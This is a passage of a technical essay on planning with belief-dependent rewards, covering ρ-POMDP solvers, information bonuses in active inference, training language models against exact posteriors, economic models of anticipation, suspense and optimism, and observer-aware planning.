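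It consists of flat pieces, however, only if $\rho$ does too. With one step left the value is just the best available $\rho$, so a curved $\rho$ gives a curved $V$. Araya-López and colleagues got round this by replacing a curved $\rho$ with a set of planes that touch it from below. For negative entropy, the plane that touches at a belief $b^*$ is $\sum_s b(s)\ln b^*(s)$. More planes give a closer fit, and the error in the final value depends on how good the fit is. (For convex $\rho$, one can also rewrite the problem as an ordinary POMDP that pays for correct guesses.)

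In 2018 Fehr and colleagues required $\rho$ to be Lipschitz-continuous instead of convex, meaning that its values at any two beliefs differ by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between them. For finite horizons, $V$ is then Lipschitz-continuous too, so the value at one belief limits the values nearby. A solver can use this to keep upper and lower bounds on $V$ and tighten them where needed. The condition covers the agent that wants to stay unsure of its column. It doesn't cover entropy, which becomes infinitely steep as the agent approaches certainty, but negative entropy is convex, so the earlier result applies. The reward with the 0.8 threshold is neither convex nor Lipschitz-continuous.

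### Why one simulated state is not enough

Computing a value for every belief is usually infeasible in large problems, so planners search forward from the current belief instead. POMCP, which David Silver and Joel Veness published in 2010, builds a tree of possible futures by repeated simulation. Each simulation draws one state from the current belief, tries a sequence of actions, and adds up the rewards. The algorithm favors actions that have done well so far, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried. Over many simulations, the average reward at each point in the tree approaches the true expectation.

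POMCP never has to work out the belief at later points in the tree, because an ordinary reward is linear in the belief and the average of $R(s,a)$ over sampled states is therefore an unbiased estimate of $R(b,a)$. Entropy is not linear in the belief, and estimating it from a few samples makes the agent look better informed, on average, than it will be. Suppose the true belief at some point is 50/50, with an entropy of 0.69 nats. An agent that estimates the belief from one sampled state puts all the probability on that state and computes an entropy of zero. The estimate averages 0.35 nats with two samples and 0.64 with ten.

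By Jensen's inequality, the error has the opposite sign for concave rewards. Thomas and colleagues saw the consequences in the "lost or found" task. With poor belief estimates, their planner overrated the branches in which the agent tried to locate itself and underrated those in which it tried to get lost. The planner then stopped visiting the underrated branches, so the estimates there never improved.

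Their remedy, ρ-POMCP(β), sends a small bag of sampled states down the tree along with the main one. When the main state produces an observation, the planner moves every state in the bag forward and weights it by how likely it makes that observation. The planner computes $\rho$ at each node from all the bags that have reached it. Thomas and colleagues prove that if $\rho$ is continuous and bounded, the estimated values of the first actions get as close as desired to the true values. The proof also covers an earlier algorithm by Bargiacchi that adds only one state per visit, so the bias from a small sample isn't permanent, but it can waste much of the search before it fades.

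They compared ρ-POMCP(β) with agents that work out all possible futures one or three steps ahead. In the museum, looking one step ahead works as well as the other methods, because every camera gives some information immediately. On a striped map where a robot must travel before it sees anything distinctive, the one-step agent earns a discounted total reward of 2.0, the three-step agent 2.8 and ρ-POMCP(β) 3.0.

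In continuous spaces the same observation practically never occurs twice, so a naive tree visits each point once and collects only one sample there. *Anytime Incremental ρPOMDP Planning in Continuous Spaces* (Benchetrit, Lev-Yehudi and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a planner called ρPOMCPOW, which limits how fast new branches appear so that later simulations return to existing points. Each simulation still carries only one state, but the planner adds that state to the collection at every point it visits and recomputes the reward there. It also replaces old reward estimates with the latest ones, whereas POMCP would average the better, later estimates with the bad early ones.

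Recomputing entropy from scratch at every visit would be slow. Benchetrit and colleagues rewrite the entropy of a weighted collection as

$$H = \ln W - \frac{1}{W}\sum_i w_i \ln w_i, \qquad W = \sum_i w_i$$

so that a new sample changes only one term in each sum, and the update takes the same time however large the collection is. For the entropy estimator that they use in continuous spaces, the cost of an update falls from the square of the number of samples to the number itself.

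ρPOMCPOW provably visits every point in its search tree a minimum number of times, and that minimum grows without limit as planning continues. The proof does not establish whether the planner converges on the best action. In a task where a robot has to reduce uncertainty about its position, ρPOMCPOW scores 29.0 after 0.1 seconds of planning, against 36.7 for a rival that gives each belief a fixed number of samples. After one second, it leads 45.9 to 38.7. Poor first estimates of the belief could explain its lower score at 0.1 seconds.

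### Expected free energy

The robot's reward in that task depends only on information. In most applications, observations also carry a penalty and the outcome at the end brings a reward or a loss. The designer adds a bonus $w \cdot I(b)$ to this ordinary reward, where $I$ is the information gain (the expected fall in entropy), and must choose the weight $w$. At the start of the Tiger problem, one signal lowers the entropy from 0.693 nats to 0.423, a gain of 0.27, whichever side the agent hears the tiger on. A second signal adds a gain of 0.145 on average.

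Active inference claims to have an answer. It is a theory from neuroscience, associated chiefly with Karl Friston, according to which the brain performs approximate Bayesian inference and chooses actions that minimise a quantity called expected free energy. The agent's preferences take the form of a probability distribution $\tilde P(o)$ over outcomes, in which an outcome it likes has a high probability. For a single step, the expected free energy of an action is

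$$G = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ln \tilde P(o)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(b' \,\|\, b)\big]$$

Theorists call the first term pragmatic value and the second epistemic value. The first is low, which is good, when the agent expects outcomes it prefers. In the second, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the new belief has moved from the old one, and its expectation equals the information gain if the hidden state does not change. Both terms are logarithms of probabilities, and the formula does not weight either one.

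In *The relationship between dynamic programming and active inference*, Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020) examine when an agent of this kind also maximises reward in Bellman's sense. They find that dynamic programming is the limiting case in which the preferred distribution puts all its weight on the trajectories with the highest reward. The usual active inference scheme compares fixed sequences of actions and is Bellman-optimal only for a horizon of one step. In Tiger, a fixed sequence such as "listen, listen, open the left door" cannot depend on what the agent hears. Sophisticated inference, a recursive version of the scheme, lets each later action depend on the agent's belief at that point. According to later work by Da Costa and colleagues, this version is Bellman-optimal for any finite horizon.

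To turn a reward $r$ into a preference, one can set $\tilde P(o) \propto e^{\lambda r(o)}$, where $\lambda$ sets how sharply the agent prefers better outcomes. Apart from a constant, minimising $G$ then means maximising $\lambda r + I$, so information has weight $1/\lambda$ relative to reward. As $\lambda$ grows without bound, all the preference goes to the best trajectories and the relative weight of information goes to zero. So in the agent that Da Costa and colleagues prove optimal for reward, curiosity can at most break ties.

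Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs*, work with a finite weight. They consider tasks in which the agent makes any number of observations, at a cost $c$ each, and then commits to an answer that ends the episode. The hidden state never changes. They put the reward directly into the recursive scheme:

$$G(\text{observe}) = c - I(b) + \mathbb{E}\big[\min_a G(a,b')\big], \qquad G(\text{commit}) = -\mathbb{E}_b[R]$$

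To show that this is a ρ-POMDP, define $V = -G$. The minimum becomes a maximum and the first equation becomes

$$V(\text{observe}) = -c + I(b) + \mathbb{E}\big[\max_a V(a,b')\big]$$

which is Bellman's equation with a reward of $-c + I(b)$ for observing. The values of committing also agree. Working backwards from the last step, the two recursions therefore give the same value to every action at every belief, and the same policy. Cooper and Velasquez extend the result to tasks in which the agent also moves about, provided that neither moving nor observing changes what it is trying to find out. A scan of a patient qualifies and a biopsy doesn't.

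The algebra is right, and the result is a useful bridge between two literatures that had little to do with each other. But the weight of 1 was already in the first equation, so the proof cannot be what justifies it. Cooper and Velasquez justify it by units, since information gain in nats has the same scale as the other terms of the free energy. (In bits the same bonus would need a weight of $\ln 2$, about 0.69. They give 1.44, which inverts the conversion.)

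### What the bonus adds up to

If the hidden state is fixed and there is no discounting, the bonuses an agent can expect over an episode of $T$ observations form a sum in which all the middle terms cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \mathbb{E}\big[H(b_t) - H(b_{t+1})\big] = H(b_0) - \mathbb{E}\big[H(b_T)\big]$$

Because the agent cannot change its initial entropy, giving it a bonus for every piece of information has the same effect as penalizing it once, when it commits, for its remaining uncertainty. The order in which the agent learned things makes no difference.

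Potential-based reward shaping is a closely related technique in reinforcement learning. The designer picks a function $\Phi$ of the situation and adds $\gamma\Phi(\text{next}) - \Phi(\text{present})$ to each reward. The additions cancel in the same way, and if $\Phi$ is zero at the end of every episode, they add the same total, $-\Phi(\text{start})$, for all policies. The best policy therefore does not change, although a learner or a shallow planner may find it faster. Information gain is shaping of this kind with $\Phi = -H$, except for the last step. For $\Phi$ to be zero at the end, the agent would have to receive a reward of $H(b_T)$, its remaining uncertainty, when it commits. Cooper and Velasquez give no such reward, so their bonus can change which policy is best.

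Information gain is not convex in the belief, because one Tiger signal brings 0.27 nats at 50/50 and none when the tiger's location is already known. But because of the cancellation, $V(b) - H(b)$ is the value of an ordinary task with a final penalty for entropy. This value is convex, so the methods for convex $\rho$ still apply after a change of variable.

With discounting, the middle terms no longer cancel completely. A small penalty for uncertainty remains at each intermediate step, proportional to $1-\gamma$, so the agent has a reason to learn early. If the hidden state can change, the reward also depends on which earlier belief the designer uses to measure information gain. Suppose the Tiger agent could shuffle the doors for free. If the designer measures each gain from the agent's prediction just before the observation, the agent can shuffle and listen indefinitely, collecting 0.27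 nats each time. If the designer measures from the belief before the shuffle, the agent loses by shuffling what it gains by listening.

### Where the bonus helps

An agent that cared only about reward and could plan to the end of the episode would not need the bonus. Cooper and Velasquez's planners look only a few steps ahead, so the bonus can stand in for benefits beyond their planning horizon.

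Their clearest result comes from Tileworld, an 8 by 8 grid with a target hidden in one cell. A scan indicates which half of the grid the target is in, with 80% accuracy, and there are six ways to halve the grid. The agent gains 10 for naming the right cell, and loses 50 for naming a wrong one and 1 for each scan. With a search depth of two, the planner that minimises expected free energy succeeds in 66.5% of episodes, while the planner that counts only reward succeeds in 2.5%, barely better than a blind guess.

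The gap is so large because scanning becomes worthwhile only with the fourth scan, and a planner that cannot look that far ahead guesses at once. Two different scans raise the probability of the best guess from 1.6% to 4%, which improves the expected result of guessing by 1.5 but carries a penalty of 2. Three scans improve it by 2.9 for a penalty of 3, and four improve it by 5.2 for a penalty of 4. Each of these scans also yields 0.19 nats of information, and a bonus of that size per scan is enough to make three scans look worthwhile. On a 6 by 6 grid, where the reward-only planner does start scanning, the success rates are almost equal, at 72.8% with the bonus and 73.7% without.

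The bonus also helps in RockSample, a standard test problem in which a robot drives around a grid of rocks. The robot gains 10 for collecting a good rock and loses 10 for a bad one, and it can check rocks from a distance, though less accurately the further away it is. On a 7 by 7 grid with eight rocks, the bonus raises the average reward from 11.75 to 19.57 and the number of good rocks collected per episode from 0.45 to 2.15. On an 11 by 11 grid with eleven rocks, the average reward is 13.64 with or without the bonus, and Cooper and Velasquez suggest that a search of depth two is too shallow there even with the bonus.

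In the Tiger problem, adding the information gain as a bonus with weight 1 does not change the best policy. Here the episode ends when the agent opens a door, so waiting does not delay the next prize, and the best policy is to wait for a lead of three signals. This takes 4.2 signals on average and earns 5.16. The experimental results are consistent with this analysis, as the planners earn 5.23 with the bonus and 5.15 without it, with standard errors of about 0.12.

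### How much a nat is worth

Cooper and Velasquez's results do not support their conclusion that active inference removes the need to tune the weight. When they vary the weight, the value that earns the most reward is 1 in two environments and 0.5 in the other three. On RockSample with eight rocks, a weight of 5 earns 20.82, compared with 19.57 for a weight of 1. In a simulated inspection of 8 machine parts, the planner earns more with no bonus than with a weight of 1 (−17.85 against −20.60), although it diagnoses fewer parts correctly. With 16 parts, a weight of 5 does better than 1 on both reward and accuracy.

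They also generated 100 random problems with two states and counted how often a weight of 1 came within 5% of the best reward, or within 0.5 if that was more. It did so in 9% of the problems when the planner looked one step ahead, 22% with two steps and 32% with three. They present this as evidence that the region where 1 works grows with the horizon. It does grow, but even with three steps, a designer who used the default of 1 would have lost more reward than that margin in about two thirds of the problems.

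Much of the case against tuning rests on a comparison with weights of 20 to 100, which lead the agent to make far too many observations. Those weights maximise the rate of correct answers, so, unsurprisingly, they earn less reward. A designer who wanted reward would have tuned for it. Cooper and Velasquez themselves say that anyone who needs near-certain accuracy should choose a higher weight.

A formal result is meant to explain when a weight of 1 is good enough. It gives the lowest weight at which an agent with two equally likely states will make one observation before it commits. Wherever mistakes are expensive this threshold is negative, because the observation is worth making for the reward alone. That is correct, but it says nothing about when to stop, which is what too high a weight gets wrong. (The thresholds they print also differ from what their formula gives for the rewards they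 list. For Tiger it gives about −139, not −5.04.)

A deeper problem is that reward has no natural unit. If we divide every reward in the Tiger problem by 100, as if changing from cents to dollars, the problem and its best policy stay the same. But the information gain is still 0.27 nats, which now far exceeds the 0.01 penalty for a signal. An agent that plans to the end with a weight of 1 then waits for a lead of four signals and earns 4.19 per episode in the original units, instead of 5.16. Multiplying the rewards by 100 instead makes the bonus irrelevant. In active inference terms, somebody has to choose $\lambda$, and putting the rewards straight into the formula amounts to choosing $\lambda = 1$ for whatever units they are in.

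This leaves a weight of 1 as a reasonable first guess when rewards run from about 1 to 100, as they do in most of these test problems. The bonus's advantage also depends on discounting. In a diagnosis task with four possible conditions and two tests, the planner's share of correct answers is 7.8 percentage points higher with the bonus than without it when there is no discounting, 1.0 point higher at $\gamma = 0.95$, and 1.6 points lower at $\gamma = 0.9$.

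### Training agents against an exact posterior

So far the agent's belief has been a list of probabilities that a program updates by Bayes' rule. A language model has no such list. It can write down what it considers possible, but what it writes may not match the evidence, and the model may not act on it. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studies models that look for a hidden answer in visual puzzles and often give up too soon. In one puzzle an object is under one of four cups. After lifting two, a model may write that two cups are still possible and then guess between them.

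The usual training method rewards only the final answer, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a careful search. Sin and colleagues instead run the training puzzles in a simulator that can compute the exact posterior, which is the belief that Bayes' rule gives from everything the model has seen. A "teacher" program plans ahead from this posterior and gives each action a probability. The reward for each turn is the logarithm of the probability that the teacher gave to the model's action. With two cups left, the model gets about 0 for lifting another cup and −7.42 for naming one, whether or not the guess is right.

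They trained three vision-language models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and tested each on three sets of tasks, two of which were not used in training. Accuracy rose in all nine combinations of model and task set, by an average of 17.1 percentage points, from about 26% to 43%. Two standard methods that reward only the final answer lowered accuracy by 1.0 and 5.1 points. A method in which another language model judges the stated beliefs against the true answer raised it by 7.9 points.

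The gain came from waiting for sufficient evidence before answering. Before training, the models had sufficient evidence when they answered in 8%, 0.4% and 36% of episodes on the three sets, compared with 51%, 12% and 74% after training. The trained models acted more consistently on their stated beliefs. When the evidence was insufficient and a model had just written that several answers were possible, trained models answered anyway in at most 2.2% of turns, compared with 3 to 68% for untrained models. Training did not make the models more accurate for a given amount of evidence, and each step brought in about as much information as before.

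This reward uses a belief, but it doesn't make knowledge the goal. The teacher values an action by the discounted probability of a correct answer, so the posterior guides training just as the Tiger agent's belief guides its choices. The reward doesn't depend on the model's stated beliefs.

Sin and colleagues did try a version that also scores the model's written belief against the posterior, which comes closer to paying an agent for what it knows. On one of the models, with a smaller training sample, the results were:

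| Reward | Puzzles like those in training | New visual puzzles | Household tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained, but states a belief) | 24.5% | 18.2% | 34.0% |
| Actions only | 35.3% | 23.9% | 55.5% |
| Actions and stated belief | 35.9% | 21.7% | 45.8% |
| Stated belief only | 24.6% | 14.6% | 19.7% |

Scoring the stated belief made it more accurate in two of the three models, at least on puzzles like those in training. For the model in the table, the share of turns on which it listed exactly the right possibilities rose from 39% to 57%. But the model also came to rely too heavily on its stated beliefs. Once it had written down a single answer, it gave that answer 98% of the time when the evidence supported only one and 95% of the time when the evidence still allowed several. Without the belief score, it answered 83% of the time in the first case and 44% in the second.

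The method works only for tasks whose rules are known, because computing the posterior requires them. The trained models also remain poor at interpreting their observations. On puzzles like those in training, they got about a third of their answers wrong even when they had sufficient evidence. The teacher, which used the exact posterior, solved 97.5% of these puzzles, while the best of the three models solved 48.5%.

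## Valuing one's own beliefs for their own sake

Unlike a robot whose designer put certainty into its reward, people care about their own beliefs without anyone arranging it. A patient suffers today because she expects an operation next week, and a football fan who has recorded a match doesn't want to hear the score before watching it. Economists have therefore tried to count hope, dread and suspense among the consequences of a decision, alongside money and health. Their models differ in whether the agent keeps to its plans and whether its beliefs stay accurate.

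### Early and late news

Suppose a coin toss decides whether a student gets a grant next year, and she can do nothing useful with the news before then. If she maximises the expected sum of her rewards, she does not care whether the toss happens today or next year. Kreps and Porteus (1978), in *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory*, give axioms for an agent who does care. No single utility function on streams of payoffs can represent such an agent's choices, because the early toss and the late toss give the same payoffs with the same probabilities.

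Their theory leads to a recursion in which the agent's value in a situation $x$ is

$$V_t(x) = \max_a\; u\big(r(x,a),\; \mathbb{E}[V_{t+1}(x')]\big)$$

where $r$ is today's reward and $u$ increases in both arguments. Bellman's equation is the special case $u(r,v) = r + \gamma v$. In general $u$ may be curved in its second argument, the expected future value.

The student gets no reward today, so her value today is $h(\mathbb{E}[V_{t+1}])$, with $h$ an increasing function. Let getting the grant be worth 100 next year and not getting it 0. If the toss happens today, her value before the toss is the average of $h(100)$ and $h(0)$. If it happens next year, she applies $h$ to the average of 100 and 0, so her value today is $h(50)$.

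| $h(v)$ | Shape | Toss today | Toss next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $v^2/100$ | convex | 50 | 25 |
| $v$ | linear | 50 | 50 |
| $10\sqrt{v}$ | concave | 50 | 71 |

The agent prefers early news if $h$ is convex and late news if $h$ is concave. Planning hardly changes, because a higher expected value tomorrow always means a higher value today. The agent can still work backwards from the last step, and the plan that looks best at the start is still best later. *Dynamic Choice Theory and Dynamic Programming* (Kreps and Porteus, 1979) extends these preferences to strategies in finite-horizon problems and obtains value functions for them.

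But a curved $h$ need not reflect any feeling about waiting for news. In the standard model, one utility function determines both how much a saver dislikes risk and how much she dislikes uneven spending over time. The recursion lets an economist set the two separately, but doing so usually makes $h$ curved, which implies a preference for early or late news. Kubler, Selden and Wei (2019), in *Time Consistency, Temporal Resolution Indifference and the Separation of Time and Risk*, state that no existing model combines time consistency, indifference to the timing of news and separate attitudes to time and risk, though they find conditions under which one model does so in a saving and investment problem. An economist who fits the recursion to savings data may therefore attribute to people a preference for early news that they don't have.

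### Dread and the appointment

In *Psychological Expected Utility Theory and Anticipatory Feelings*, Caplin and Leahy (2001) model an agent who maximises expected utility over outcomes that include what she feels before the uncertainty resolves. For example, an investor who expects to worry until her shares pay out may demand a higher return for holding them. Caplin and Leahy show that such feelings can affect asset prices and make an agent's plans inconsistent over time.

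Suppose that keeping a medical appointment tomorrow will be worth 10 to a patient, but being sure today that she will go causes her dread worth $-12$. The plan to go is worth $10 - 12 = -2$ and the plan to stay away is worth 0, so today she prefers to stay away. Tomorrow the dread will be over whatever she does, so she will go, because going will then be worth 10 and staying away 0.

If she can foresee this, she cannot expect to stay away. She spends today in dread, keeps the appointment, and ends up with −2. She would give up as much as 2 to cancel irreversibly today. Bellman's equation assumes that improving tomorrow's best option cannot make today worse. That assumption fails here because today's feelings depend on what she expects to do tomorrow. *Anticipatory Utility*, a summary of Andrew Caplin's research, notes that economists usually handle changing tastes strategically. They treat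 the patient today and the patient tomorrow as two players, and the first has to predict what the second will do.

Dread may also grow faster than the probability of the thing dreaded. Suppose her dread is $12p^2$ when she thinks she will go with probability $p$, so that it is only 3 when she is half sure. Her best plan today is then to go with probability 5/12, which is worth about 2.1. But she would need someone else to run the lottery and enforce the result, because tomorrow she will want to go whatever the result is.

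The best result, worth 10, is to expect to stay away and then go. Only someone who is wrong about what she will do can get it.

### Suspense and surprise

People also seek out some kinds of uncertainty. Ely, Frankel and Kamenica (2015) observe in *Suspense and Surprise* that people follow sport and foreign news even when they have no decision to make. A reader of detective stories wants information in instalments. A function $h$ that is convex everywhere, or concave everywhere, cannot describe her, because it makes her want all the information as early or as late as possible.

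Ely and colleagues define a period as suspenseful if the reader's next belief has a high variance, and as surprising if her belief has just moved a long way. With $b_t(s)$ for the probability she gives to state $s$ after period $t$, her utility over $T$ periods is one of

$$U_{\text{suspense}} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} u\Big(\mathbb{E}_t \sum_s \big(b_{t+1}(s)-b_t(s)\big)^2\Big)$$

$$U_{\text{surprise}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} u\Big(\sum_s \big(b_t(s)-b_{t-1}(s)\big)^2\Big)$$

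The function $u$ is increasing and strictly concave, with $u(0)=0$, and the baseline version uses the square root. Suspense depends on what the belief might become next, while surprise depends only on how the belief has just changed.

In a novel with two chapters and two equally likely suspects, if the first chapter names the murderer, suspense is $\sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.71$ before that chapter and zero before the next. If the first chapter instead contains a clue that points to the right suspect 85% of the time, and the second names the murderer, suspense is about 0.5 before each chapter, or 1.0 in all, which is almost exactly the maximum. The expected squared movement of the belief adds up to the same total however the author spreads the information across chapters, so with a concave $u$ an even spread maximises total suspense. Ely and colleagues prove that the suspense-maximising policy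 keeps suspense constant from period to period.

Surprise in the same novel is 0.71 if the clue turns out to be right and 1.70 if it turns out to be misleading, for an average of 0.86. A less reliable clue, right 75% of the time, raises the average to 0.88, the highest possible with two chapters.

An author who has reached the last chapter will therefore be tempted to make the unlikely suspect guilty. But if readers expect this, they will not trust the clue, and their beliefs will not change until the end. Ely and colleagues point out that to maximise surprise, she must commit to writing some dull books. Suspense does not create this problem, because it is the same whichever ending she chooses.

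Surprise is a reward of the form $\rho(b,a,b')$, as in a ρ-POMDP. Suspense depends only on the present belief and the next signal. An agent who chooses her own signals can therefore plan for surprise or suspense with Bellman's equation over beliefs.

The formulas have some support. Li, Bramley and Gureckis (2021), in *Expectations about future learning influence moment-to-moment feelings of suspense*, tested the definition of suspense with a task based on blackjack, and their data supported it. Buraimo, Forrest and colleagues (2020), in *UNSCRIPTED DRAMA*, used close to 50,000 minutes of television audience figures for English Premier League football and found that suspense and surprise both help explain how many people watch. So does what they call shock, the gap between the present probabilities of each result and those before kick-off. (To plan for shock, an agent would have to remember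 her first belief as well as her latest one.)

The evidence on spoilers is less favourable. Under both formulas, learning everything at once is the worst way to learn it, yet Ely and colleagues cite an experiment in which readers preferred stories that had been spoiled. They reply that readers showed this preference only when the experimenters announced the spoiler, not when it was part of the text, so readers may have been responding to what they thought the experimenters wanted. They also acknowledge that dividing a story into more periods raises the attainable total, in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$ in the baseline version, so comparing stories of different lengths requires rescaling their totals.

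### Choosing what to believe

A reader of detective stories enjoys changes in her beliefs, but she still updates by Bayes' rule. In *Optimal Expectations*, Brunnermeier and Parker (2005) drop the assumption that beliefs match the true probabilities. They reason that if people enjoy looking forward to good things, accurate beliefs need not make them as well off as possible.

In their model the agent's happiness at time $t$ is $\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t[U]$, the lifetime utility she expects according to her own beliefs, including what she remembers and what she looks forward to. Her well-being is the average of this over her life:

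$$W = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t[U]\Big]$$

The outer expectation uses the true probabilities. Optimal expectations are the beliefs that maximize $W$, given that the agent will act on them. The agent cannot assign a positive probability to something impossible, so she may be too hopeful about her lottery ticket but cannot believe she might win without one.

Consider a gambler who can bet any share of her wealth, at even odds, on an event whose true probability is 0.6. Her utility is the logarithm of her final wealth. If she believes the probability is $q$, she bets the share $2q-1$. In the first period she looks forward to the result, and in the second she gets it. Multiplying the utilities by 100, so that small values are roughly percentage changes in wealth, gives:

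| Believed probability | Share bet | Anticipated utility | True expected utility | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 20% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.61 | 22% | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 0.70 | 40% | 8.2 | −0.2 | 4.0 |
| 0.82 | 64% | 22.2 | −11.2 | 5.5 |
| 0.90 | 80% | 36.8 | −29.1 | 3.8 |

Moving her belief from 0.60 to 0.61 adds about 0.4 to her anticipated utility and takes only 0.02 from what she can really expect. Small mistakes near the best bet do very little harm, whereas the pleasure of optimism grows in proportion to the bias. Brunnermeier and Parker show that, in general, some optimism is therefore beneficial. As the bias grows, the losses from mistakes become large, and in this example the best belief is about 0.82.

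The same trade-off makes people more realistic when errors would do more harm. An agent with optimal expectations turns down fair insurance against an uncertain income if the risk is small, and continues to expect a good income. If the risk is large, her optimal beliefs are realistic enough that she buys the insurance. Identical people may also disagree. In one of Brunnermeier and Parker's examples, the true probability that an asset does well is 0.75. In equilibrium, 78% of investors put the probability at 0.82 and buy the asset, while the other 22% put it at 0.38 and bet against it.

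Once her initial beliefs are set, the agent updates them by Bayes' rule and finds her best plan by ordinary dynamic programming, because her beliefs, though wrong, are consistent over time.

But the gambler cannot believe 0.82 if she knows she picked this number because it was pleasant. She would have no reason to think it true, and she would lose both the pleasure and the wish to bet so much. Brunnermeier and Parker answer that a hard-wired, subconscious process sets her beliefs. She does not know that her beliefs may be biased, so she can't use the theory to work out the true probabilities. They add that if she did know, it would make sense to allow only beliefs whose errors she could not detect.

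This answer avoids the contradiction, but nobody can then follow the theory as advice. The theory describes beliefs that people might have, and it requires some part of the mind to respond to the true odds without the rest being aware of them. The answer also limits what the theory can explain. Brunnermeier and Parker note that an agent may be better off without some piece of news but would not choose to delay it, because she takes her beliefs as given and, by those beliefs, free information cannot hurt her (Good's theorem).

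### Declining a perfect test

Some people refuse news even when it bears on large decisions. In *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2011) studied people at risk of Huntington's disease, an incurable degenerative disorder that usually begins around age 40. A child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting the gene that causes it, and everyone who has the gene eventually becomes ill. Since 1993 a blood test has shown for certain who carries it.

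The data come from a study that followed 1,001 people at about 40 sites in the United States and Canada between 1999 and 2010. All had a close relative with the disease, and none had taken the test when they joined. About every nine months they answered questions, including how likely they thought they were to carry the gene, on a scale from 0 to 100. An investigator also examined them for signs of the disease and recorded, without telling them, how confident he or she was that they had it.

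Fewer than 10% took the test. Oster and colleagues found that people with stronger signs were more likely to take it, often to confirm what their symptoms already suggested. Untested people were also far too optimistic. Among those whose signs made the investigator at least 99% sure that they carried the gene, the average estimate of their own chance was 52%, and 11% said they had no chance of carrying it. Many made decisions consistent with these beliefs. After adjustment for demographic differences, people who knew they carried the gene were more than twice as likely to retire as those who were certain they did not. People who were unsure retired at the same rate as those who were certain they did not carry it, even when their symptoms indicated a risk of 90% or more.

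Oster and colleagues explain this with a version of optimal expectations in which an untested person can choose what to believe and a tested person can't. Suppose health is worth 10 in anticipation and 10 again in reality, illness is worth 0, and planning for the wrong one costs 4. At a true risk of 50%, the three possibilities compare as follows:

- An untested person with accurate beliefs expects 3 in each period, or 6 in total.
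- A tested person expects 10 in total, because she always plans correctly.
- An untested person who is sure that she is healthy enjoys 10 in anticipation and can really expect 3 afterwards, or 13 in total.

Someone who can only hold realistic beliefs should take the test, but an optimist, who is able to believe that she is healthy, loses 3 by taking it. A higher risk can make testing better for the optimist too. If she loses 12 by planning wrongly and 1.5 from the test itself, she does better untested at a risk of 50% but better tested at 90%. This fits the finding that people with stronger signs of illness are more likely to get tested.

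Low testing rates alone would not be strong evidence for the model. People are slow to do many beneficial things, such as sorting out their pensions, and Oster and colleagues accept that a large enough hidden drawback to testing could explain the low rates. Someone with accurate beliefs might also refuse the test because they dread being certain of illness. None of these explanations accounts for a person with unmistakable signs who says that she has no chance of carrying the gene.

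Some of the optimism may have a simpler cause. The participants all knew when they joined the study that they were at 50% risk, and nobody told them what the examiner had seen. If most of them never revised that figure, that would explain the average of 52%, but not the 11% who said zero.

The study thus favours optimal expectations over both ordinary expected utility and dread with accurate beliefs. But the person in Oster and colleagues' model declines the test partly so that she can still believe she is healthy. Brunnermeier and Parker's agent could not reason that way, because she takes her beliefs to be accurate. Brunnermeier and Parker can keep their answer to the objection only if the unconscious process that sets her beliefs also leads her to decline the test.

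## Acting on what an observer will believe

An agent can choose what someone else will believe more easily than it can choose its own beliefs for the pleasure of holding them, because in the second case it must not notice the choice. To choose another person's belief, the agent predicts what she will conclude from what she sees, then acts so that she reaches the desired conclusion. For example, a self-driving car approaching a crosswalk can save time by keeping up its speed and braking late, but a pedestrian who sees it coming fast cannot tell whether it will stop. A car that takes her belief into account brakes earlier than it needs to.

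### Observer-aware MDPs

Miura and Zilberstein, in *A Unifying Framework for Observer-Aware Planning and its Complexity*, built a general model from such examples in 2021, the observer-aware MDP (OAMDP). It takes an MDP whose states and actions both parties can see, and replaces the reward function with three things:

- A set $\Theta$ of types. A type is something about the agent that the observer does not know, such as its goal or what it is capable of.
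- A belief function $B$. Given the history $h_t$ of states and actions so far, it returns the probability that the observer assigns to each type.
- A reward $R(s,a,b)$ that depends on the state, the action and the observer's belief $b = B(h_t)$.

An agent in an OAMDP maximises the expected discounted sum of $R(s_t,a_t,B(h_t))$, where $B$ is its assumption about how an observer interprets its behaviour. It knows the state and its own type, so unlike an agent in a ρ-POMDP, it has nothing to find out.

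In principle $B$ can be any function of the history. Miura and Zilberstein mostly use a Bayesian observer described by the cognitive scientists Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum, who found that people's judgements about an agent's goal correlate well with what Bayes' rule gives. For each type $\theta$, this observer imagines an agent that chooses better actions more often:

$$\hat\pi(a\mid s,\theta) = \frac{e^{Q_\theta(s,a)/\tau}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q_\theta(s,a')/\tau}}, \qquad b'(\theta) \propto \hat\pi(a\mid s,\theta)\, b(\theta)$$

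Here $Q_\theta(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ and then acting optimally for type $\theta$. The formula on the left is a softmax, and the temperature $\tau$ sets how reliably the observer expects the agent to pick the best action. (The update on the right assumes that actions have the same effects for every type.)

### One junction, two goals

Suppose an agent at a junction can go left or ahead. It is heading for goal L, but the observer thinks goals L and R equally likely. Both actions serve L equally well, whereas an agent heading for R would lose 2 by going left. With a temperature of 1, the observer expects an L-agent to go left half the time and an R-agent to do so with probability $e^{-2}/(1+e^{-2}) \approx 0.12$. Her belief in L after each action is therefore

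$$b'(L\mid \text{left}) = \frac{0.5}{0.5+0.12} \approx 0.81, \qquad b'(L\mid \text{ahead}) = \frac{0.5}{0.5+0.88} \approx 0.36$$

An agent with an ordinary reward is indifferent between the two actions. If it also gains when the observer recognises its goal, this belief term breaks the tie and it goes left. Going ahead is just as good a way to reach L, but it counts as evidence against L because an R-agent would go ahead more often than an L-agent.

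These figures depend on how rational the observer takes the agent to be. At a temperature of 4, going left raises her belief in L only to 0.57, because she would attribute much of what she sees to carelessness. At a temperature of 0.5, going left raises her belief to 0.97.

### Legible, explicable, predictable

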